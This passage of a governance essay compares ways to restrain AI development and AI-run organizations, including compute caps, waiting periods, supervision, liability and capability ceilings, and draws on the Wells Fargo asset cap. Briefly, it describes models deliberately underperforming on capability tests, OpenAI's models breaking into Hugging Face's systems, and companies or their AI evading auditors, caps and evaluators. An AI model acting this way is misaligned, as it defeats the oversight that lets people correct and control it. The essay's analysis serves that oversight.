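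Her slow path still ends in a dramatic event, but a gate on that event would be of little use, because nobody gives 60 days' notice of an attack on a power grid. In her account, a modest shock could also collapse a sufficiently fragile society, so preventing one attack would leave it vulnerable to the next.

Kasirzadeh therefore proposes different oversight for decisive and accumulative risks. For decisive risks she wants centralized control of advanced AI development, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and gates would fit easily into such a system. For accumulative risks she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly finds that gradual loss of control has no single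 agent or defining event. Addressing it would then largely mean managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's basic needs are met.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a path that needs no triggering event. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

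Suppose AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, so most companies hand over more and more decisions. Wages shrink, so people have less influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil. The companies can use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion in ways that speed this up. Even if no AI system seizes power or disobeys anyone, people may end up with little influence over what happens, though they still vote and own some property, and in the worst case they can't afford food or land.

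Many of the steps in this story would be easy to gate. American law already requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice before most mass layoffs. But companies make these decisions largely independently of one another, so the notice only postpones them. If AI would otherwise take over most jobs in 20 years, the notice would delay that by two months. A company can also avoid the notice by not replacing people who leave.

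A permanent limit could do more than a delay. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems may own. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more valuable a forbidden activity is, the more a company gains by evading the limit. A country that was the only one to enforce these limits could also fall behind other countries.

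### Does every route to power pass through a gate?

A serious reply to this pessimism is that an organization eventually needs computers, money or physical force to take over much of the world, because writing articles isn't enough. A government can gate those without recognizing the campaign that leads up to them. Any plan that also needs people's cooperation can fail if they refuse, even if the law has no gate.

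The reply is probably strongest for compute. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that frontier AI's dependence on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain gives efforts to restrain it considerable leverage. Large purchases are also slow. Epoch AI, a research group, used 2025 figures to estimate how long it takes a company to get compute:

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Typical time |
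|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Build a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Long construction times make the biggest projects easy to see coming, though some companies build much faster. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days. A 60-day wait might not delay a two-year project if there is slack in the schedule, but officials could use the two years to inspect the project and, if necessary, refuse permission to switch it on.

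Even a wait that slack in the schedule couldn't absorb would have a limited effect. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If every addition arrived 60 days late, the company would always have about 12% less compute than it would without the delay, but its compute would still grow at the same rate.

Small rentals are the main way around a compute gate. An organization could split $1 billion worth of computing into 50 rentals of $20 million and arrange each one within days. The gate would then work only if someone added up the rentals across providers and knew which customers were the same organization. An AI company might not need to buy anything, because it already owns more compute than most governments.

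There are fewer opportunities to gate the movement of money. A company with ten million subscribers paying $20 a month takes in $2.4 billion a year, and no sensible rule would hold back those payments. A bank could delay a $500 million transfer, but the company can also gain influence through thousands of smaller purchases, salaries and gifts.

Physical force is easier to gate when an organization has to get it from someone else. An AI-run company that wanted an army would have to buy weapons, and arms makers and governments could refuse to supply them. But Kulveit and colleagues also worry about governments that automate their own police and armed forces. Each contract for that automation would still have a date and an official who could refuse to sign it, though the official may want the more obedient police force it would provide.

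A gate can stop dangerous acts only if whoever runs it can tell which acts to refuse. A DNA sequence is itself evidence of danger, but a chip order usually isn't, because an organization planning serious harm buys the same chips as one designing medicines. Suppose one in 1,000 large compute purchases is part of a dangerous plan, and officials would refuse 80% of the dangerous purchases and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 purchases, they would refuse about 50 harmless ones and, on average, 0.8 dangerous ones. A government might accept that many mistaken refusals for nuclear material, but probably not for computing, which is so widely useful. It could instead cap everyone's purchases, which would restrict harmless buyers too but wouldn't require officials to judge anyone's plans.

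Carlsmith warns that international restraint could itself concentrate power, since someone has to control the restraints. A government that decides who may own large amounts of compute would gain great influence over the economy. If that government used AI to run its own police and tax office, the gate on companies would not protect citizens from it.

The need for people's cooperation slows much of the conduct that is hard to gate. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organizational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in AI capabilities will. The obstacles they list include regulation, professional norms, organizational inertia and political pushback. An AI system might design a drug in a day, but clinical trials take years. Likewise, the hospitals in the earlier example wouldn't all sign at once.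 Some would wait to see how the software worked elsewhere, and surgeons might refuse to use it.

The great advantage of these obstacles over a gate is that nobody has to name the dangerous act in advance. But they slow useful changes as well as harmful ones. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want to preserve institutions as a source of stability but also to reform them, for instance by speeding up drug testing. Such reforms, if successful, would remove some of the delay that the reply relies on.

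People may also cooperate too readily. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which managers willingly hand decisions to AI because it makes better ones, and customers willingly buy from AI-run companies because they are cheaper. Refusing also becomes more expensive as competitors adopt AI, so the need for consent is likely to constrain AI-run organizations less later in the process than at the start.

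Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such accounts underestimate how much people will fight back. He criticizes Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it, and for imagining a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so the prospect of losing control could be enough to set off large political conflicts.

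Jedlička's criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and they answer that pressure in one part of society weakens resistance in the others. For example, a union can strike for limits on AI only while the employer still needs its members' work. But Jedlička is probably right that a slow process gives opponents more chances to organize than a sudden one. Workers who fear losing their jobs in ten years can vote and strike now, while their employers still need them.

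Gates at a seller or a bank also work best while people still run those businesses. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies increasingly prefer to trade with one another because those trades are faster. An AI-run chip supplier selling to an AI-run data center might have no employee who could become suspicious and refuse the order. The law could still require the supplier to check its customers, but a government would need a way to make sure the supplier's AI systems did so.

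## What can restrain conduct that has no gate?

When a government can't name a dangerous act in advance, it can limit how much of a resource an organization uses, supervise the organization as a whole, or respond to what the organization produces. These methods can apply to conduct that has no start date and needs no outside supplier, such as internal AI research.

### Capping research compute

Dean and Larsen would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research, meaning work that makes AI models more capable. Nobody would have to decide which experiments are dangerous. The compute that agents use to make 100 small improvements to a company's training software would count towards the same limit as the compute used for a large training run.

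A company would first log every job on its chips, including who started it, when it ran, and which model, code or data it used. If an AI agent launched the job, the log would link the job to that agent. The company would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and estimate how much compute sat idle because of breakdowns, spares or new machines not yet in use. Every two weeks or so it would publish each category's share of compute, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capability research. An outside auditor would check the report.

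Dean and Larsen give these examples of how a company might divide its compute:

| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the cap costs the company much less than switching off the chips would.

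How much compute goes to safety may matter more than a cap. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a pessimistic case and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. This challenges the case for a cap, but the result depends on how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured well.

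### How much a cap would slow research

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. That is almost three times the 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimate for a 60-day wait, although the two estimates are for slightly different milestones. Dean and Larsen still think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they would use the time to put more durable rules in place.

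In a modified version of the AI Futures Project's simulation, a larger cut, with research compute reduced tenfold, makes a company's progress about six times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8). The company keeps the models it has already trained but has a tenth of the compute for experiments, automated researchers and further training. Progress slows tenfold at first, then partly recovers because the company keeps finding better methods, and its rate of finding them falls by less than a factor of ten.

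Going from 66% of compute to 15% is a cut of about 4.4-fold. If the slowdown follows the same pattern, progress would be roughly three times slower. Work that would have taken five and a half months would then take about a year longer, which is consistent with Dean and Larsen's estimate. (The 66% is only their example, so the match may be partly luck.)

The formula Tadepalli uses suggests a smaller effect. If research labor stayed the same, a 4.4-fold cut in compute would roughly halve the pace of software progress. But automated researchers run on the same chips, so a cap would probably reduce labor too.

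A percentage cap also allows more research as the company grows. If its total compute grows 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, the company would return to its old amount of research compute in a little under two years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which the length of tasks AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. In such a model, a one-time cut delays a company's progress but doesn't change its long-run pace.

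A cap on compute would be stricter. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limiting research to 10% of companies' compute spending at the end of 2026, or to none. But a fixed amount of compute supports more research as software becomes more efficient. The time-horizon model assumes that software can't drive runaway progress without more compute. If that assumption is wrong, a government would have to keep lowering the cap to get the same effect.

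Others want a limit that officials can adjust in both directions. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof prefers caps that rise at an adjustable rate, or variable-rate taxes, to a complete pause. Nobody knows exactly when extra time would be most valuable, and pausing too early could waste it.

### Hidden and mislabeled compute

A company under a cap has a reason to disguise its research as other work. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all its compute, a company under a 15% cap could use 21% for research. That is two-fifths more than the cap allows, but less than a third of the 66% in the example.

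The random sample of projects would make large-scale mislabeling fairly easy to catch. Suppose a company disguises capability research as safety work, and the disguised projects use 10% of the compute in the group being sampled. A sample of 30, chosen in proportion to compute, has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If the disguised share is 2%, the chance is 45% for one report but close to 100% over a year of reports. Someone still has to recognize the project from its description, which the company wrote.

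Work for customers is harder to check. Some customers have an agreement that the AI company won't keep their data, so the log contains no transcript of their requests. The AI company could try to pass off its own research as work for such a customer.

Auditors who sample a company's log can't find a job that was never recorded there. A company might rent chips through another firm and run experiments on them, so auditors need a reliable list of all the chips the company uses in addition to its log of jobs. They also have to convert different chips into a common unit. If a new chip does the work of three old ones but the company counts it as two, the company understates the computing used for research on the new chips by a third.

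Dean and Larsen want companies to make these reports in documents where false statements are punishable, starting with the safety framework that California's law requires and later moving to financial disclosures. Executives might still lie, or not know what their staff were hiding. But a chief executive who could be held liable for the figures would have a strong reason to check them first.

### Caps or lags?

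Enforcing a waiting period also requires this accounting. A deployment lag is a rule that keeps new models out of AI research for a set time. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that enforcing one means checking that no internal job runs a restricted model. An auditor also has to check that the company isn't getting research from a model it has released to customers, or from a competitor's model. If the records omit some of the company's chips, the restricted model could be running on those.

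The main practical advantage of a waiting period is that it sounds simple, but that advantage mostly disappears once someone has to enforce it. A company that lets auditors see where all its compute goes has already done much of the work needed to enforce either rule. Lifland therefore wants disclosure before governments or companies settle on a limit.

elifland and romeo compare the two directly and find caps about as good as lags or slightly better, though they say they could easily change their minds. A cap slows research as soon as it takes effect, while a lag has its largest effect later, when models are improving faster. If politics were no obstacle, they would use both. If one turned out to be much easier to pass, they would support that one.

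Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal deployment to reallocating compute. He mostly has in mind a system in which risk assessments determine when a company must slow down. Blocking a model's use fits such a system well because the assessment and the restriction concern the same model. A compute cap would also restrict the company's harmless experiments. But elifland and romeo compare the policies as standalone rules, so the disagreement is partly about whether a risk assessment would trigger the rule.

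They also discuss a freeze, which would bar models above a set capability level from AI research for as long as the rule lasted. A freeze doesn't expire after 60 days, so a company would gain nothing by waiting. A cap has the same advantage, and it also slows the search for better methods, so fewer unused improvements pile up than when a rule only delays training runs.

### A bank that couldn't grow

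Governments have little experience of capping a whole organization, but the Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, capped Wells Fargo's assets for more than seven years. The bank's employees had opened millions of accounts and credit cards without customers' permission. According to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*, the Fed responded on February 2, 2018, by barring the bank from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets, its size at the end of 2017.

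The cap limited Wells Fargo's total size but didn't forbid any type of business, so the bank had to decide what to give up. In a statement that Dodd Frank Update quotes, the Fed stressed that the bank could still take deposits and make loans as long as it stayed under the limit.

To stay under the Fed's asset cap, Wells Fargo first cut deposits, which a bank has to hold as cash or put into loans and other assets. *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order* reports that the bank pushed out $15 billion of deposits from other financial institutions in early 2018. *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo* puts its assets at $1.895 trillion by the end of that year, 3% less than a year earlier. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor who studied the cap, told InsuranceNewsNet in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* that the bank lost 2.2% of aggregate bank deposits because of it.

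The bank also changed how it used the assets the cap allowed. *How the Fed's asset cap changed Wells Fargo* describes how the bank cut its cash and expanded its reverse repo business, in which a bank makes short-term loans against securities. The cap also held back commercial lending and led to departures from the wealth management business, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo*. Ivey (2025), in *Fed Removes Asset Cap on Wells Fargo*, links the bank's retreat from mortgages to the cap and to its other regulatory problems.

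The pandemic made the limit harder for Wells Fargo to stay under. Companies rushed to borrow in the spring of 2020, and the bank had to sell assets quickly to make room for the loans, according to International Business Times' *Wells Fargo Forced To Unload Numerous Assets During Spring*. The bank also turned away deposits. In April the Fed agreed not to count loans made under government relief programs for small businesses toward the limit. A cap on research compute might need a similar exception, for example if a company had to retrain a model urgently to stop it causing harm.

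InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* estimated that the cap had lost the bank about $4 billion in profits after two and a half years, but that assumes the bank would otherwise have grown as fast as the rest of the industry, which it might not have done after the scandal. Early in 2025, a Citigroup analyst thought weak demand for loans was holding back new business more than the cap was. Even so, The Daily Upside's *Freed from Asset Cap, Wells Fargo Ramps up Lending* reports that loans in the corporate and investment banking business rose 14% in the last three months of 2025, after the cap had ended.

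Before the Fed lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and have an outside party review the changes (Federal Reserve, 2025). A fixed wait would have ended on schedule whether or not the bank had improved. The wider enforcement action ended in March 2026, after a second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The cap limited the bank's size but not its conduct, including how it treated existing customers. A letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists further penalties, including a $35 million fine from the Securities and Exchange Commission for failing to act in the best interest of investment clients.

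Wells Fargo does many things at once, and the cap constrained it anyway, because nearly everything a bank does takes up room on its balance sheet. AI research uses compute in much the same way, so a limit on compute could constrain it too. But accountants have long measured bank assets, and nobody has yet had to enforce a limit on research compute. An AI company would also choose what to give up, as the bank did, and would presumably drop its least promising experiments first. If so, cutting its compute by three-quarters would reduce its results by less than three-quarters.

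### Supervising the organization

A cap requires a quantity that can be counted. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose rules that apply to a company based on the kind of company it is. In their example, the rules cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI companies are more like banks than drug makers. A pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does next, so American law regulates drugs mostly one product at a time. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so the law regulates many banks as institutions. An AI company could guard its research secrets badly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or use a model to trade on financial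 markets. A rule about the properties of individual models would miss much of the danger.

Rules about models also go out of date. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at coding than many frontier models but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

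Supervising the company avoids some of the trouble over what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and report especially risky decisions as it makes them. If the company improved a model by 3% every week, the next report would cover the combined improvement, whatever it called each version.

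Companies might try to avoid the rules by splitting their research spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

They take more seriously the objection that the rules would miss dangerous models from companies that spend less, and they admit they have no very good answer. The gap is wider for AI-run organizations in general. A lender whose agents decide 10,000 loan applications a month may rent its models and spend nothing on AI research, so a government would need another trigger to cover it, such as the number of customers or the share of decisions that AI makes. Once the lender was covered, examiners could compare thousands of its decisions and find an unfair pattern that nobody could see in a single refusal.

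Whoever decides which companies to supervise must also decide what to require of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without endorsing any. The lightest would only require companies to disclose information. Stricter ones might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. Under the strictest, inspectors would watch companies constantly, as they watch nuclear plants. Disclosure alone might change little at a company willing to accept bad publicity.

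### Evaluators inside the company

AI companies have voluntarily started to give outside examiners access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR much the same access as employees, and it compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

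OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

Access of this kind can reveal things that testing a finished product can't. For example, METR used internal data and interviews with researchers to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. An evaluator who stays inside can also follow a gradual change, such as agents taking over more of a research team's decisions, without having to pick the day it became dangerous.

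Six people can't follow everything in a company where 1,000 agents might take 24,000 consequential actions a day. They have to choose which records to read and which systems to test, and a company that knew their choices could be more careful in those areas. At OpenAI, the agreed scope may also exclude some questions from the start.

Bank examiners' power comes mainly from the agency behind them, which can fine a bank that ignores them or stop it growing, as the Fed did with Wells Fargo. The comparison with METR leaves this out, since METR can only report what it finds. Its reports may still influence customers, employees and legislators, but a company under pressure from competitors could put up with the criticism.

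### Making companies pay for harm

Liability can cover conduct that no rule described in advance, because a court looks at the damage afterwards. For example, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face was an identifiable victim and could describe what had happened. Similarly, if an AI-run lender treated borrowers unfairly, they could sue once someone had compared the lender's decisions.

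SB 1047 would have used liability for the worst cases. It would have required developers to have safety plans and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. California's attorney general could have sought damages from a developer whose carelessness led to such a harm.

A threshold like that is poorly suited to harm that builds up. A company that caused $10 million of damage in each of 100 unrelated incidents would do $1 billion of damage, yet probably never cause a critical harm. Liability doesn't help much either if nobody can trace the damage. The voters who changed their minds during a two-year influence campaign couldn't easily prove that an AI assistant had persuaded them, or put a monetary value on their old opinion.

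The threat of a lawsuit could deter an AI-run firm if its AI systems try to protect its profits. The threat would not work if the systems had other aims, or if they expected to control the courts by the time anyone sued.

### A ceiling on capability

A government could also limit how capable AI may become, however a company gets there. On November 30, 2026, the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such a limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI development to continue, but with superintelligence kept within limits relative to people's capabilities, so that people keep control of their future.

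Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the proposal's two principles: "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and successive capability thresholds that companies could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The ceiling could indeed keep rising, but a threshold would still stop a company that couldn't show adequate safeguards, provided someone independent judged the evidence.

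Each threshold is a permission requirement, with a measurement in place of a notice. This addresses several ways around a waiting period. The rule applies to any result above the threshold, whether a company trained a new model, gave an old one better tools or made 100 small changes to its software.

This approach depends on the measurement. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as part of a shared standard. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models score lower. Anyone with the model and a sample of text can calculate perplexity, which makes it easier to agree on than a test of "intelligence".

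But two systems with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that reasoning models do better on many tasks when given more time, and that companies can combine many small models into one system. Neither change has to improve the underlying model's predictions of text. A ceiling would therefore also need other tests, and a company might deliberately make its models do badly on those.

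Westover has a more basic objection to letting companies proceed once they have made a convincing case for safety. Nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while under heavy pressure to approve models, and companies might continue much as before with official approval. Regulators could also favor some companies over others. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may have weaker brakes than expected.

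A model just below the ceiling could also be stolen, along with the methods for building a better one. Westover therefore prefers limits such as a six-month lag or a compute cap, which would start now without waiting for evidence about a particular model. But a fixed limit applies even if the danger turns out to be small, whereas a ceiling wouldn't hold back a company with good enough safeguards.

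Nobody can yet enforce a ceiling on how intelligent future AI systems become. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reports hearing several speakers at an AI conference in October say that society may want a ceiling, though they offered few details. Newton argues that no single company or country could impose such a limit, and that the US government opposed one at the time.

### Compared with a waiting period

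| Method | How soon it restrains | Main cost | What officials need to know | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before research use | Slowly at first, more as models improve faster | Researchers use older models | Which model each job uses | Improve the older model, or use the new one secretly |
| Compute cap | As soon as research loses its chips | Fewer experiments, including harmless ones | Where all the compute goes | Hide or mislabel compute |
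| Supervision | Once examiners understand the company | Staff time and the risk of leaks | How the whole company works | Keep problems away from the examiners |
| Liability | At once if it deters, years later if it doesn't | Lawsuits and excessive caution | Who caused the harm and how much | Cause harm that nobody can trace |
| Capability ceiling | When a model reaches a threshold | The most capable models arrive later | What each model can do | Do badly on the tests |

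A wait compares well on cost if the company is allowed to sell its new model in the meantime. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI companies have only a short time to earn good profits on a model before competitors catch up, so every week of delay in releasing it is expensive. Neither a wait that applies only to research nor a compute cap uses up that time, and the cap leaves more chips for customers.

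Speed also affects the cap and the wait differently. If an AI-run organization did its work ten times faster on the same chips, a compute cap would allow it ten times as much research. A 60-day wait would still last 60 days, and the organization would give up more research by waiting. But an organization that worked faster by using ten times as many chips would run into the compute cap.

None of these methods suits all conduct that is hard to gate. Dependence is probably the easiest to limit with a cap. If an AI-run company offered free scheduling software to hospitals, a government could bar any one supplier from serving more than a third of them. Officials would only have to count contracts, which they could do before the hospitals became unable to manage without the company. The supplier might set up a second company to serve another third, so the rule would have to treat companies under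 common control as one.

An influence campaign has no comparable number. A supervisor with access to the company's AI assistant could ask each new version 10,000 questions about the disputed law and check whether the answers had shifted. That could reveal the bias within days, long before a court could trace its effect on a vote. But the supervisor would have to think of testing that law, and the company's agents could still write to legislators, advise charities and talk to journalists without using the assistant.
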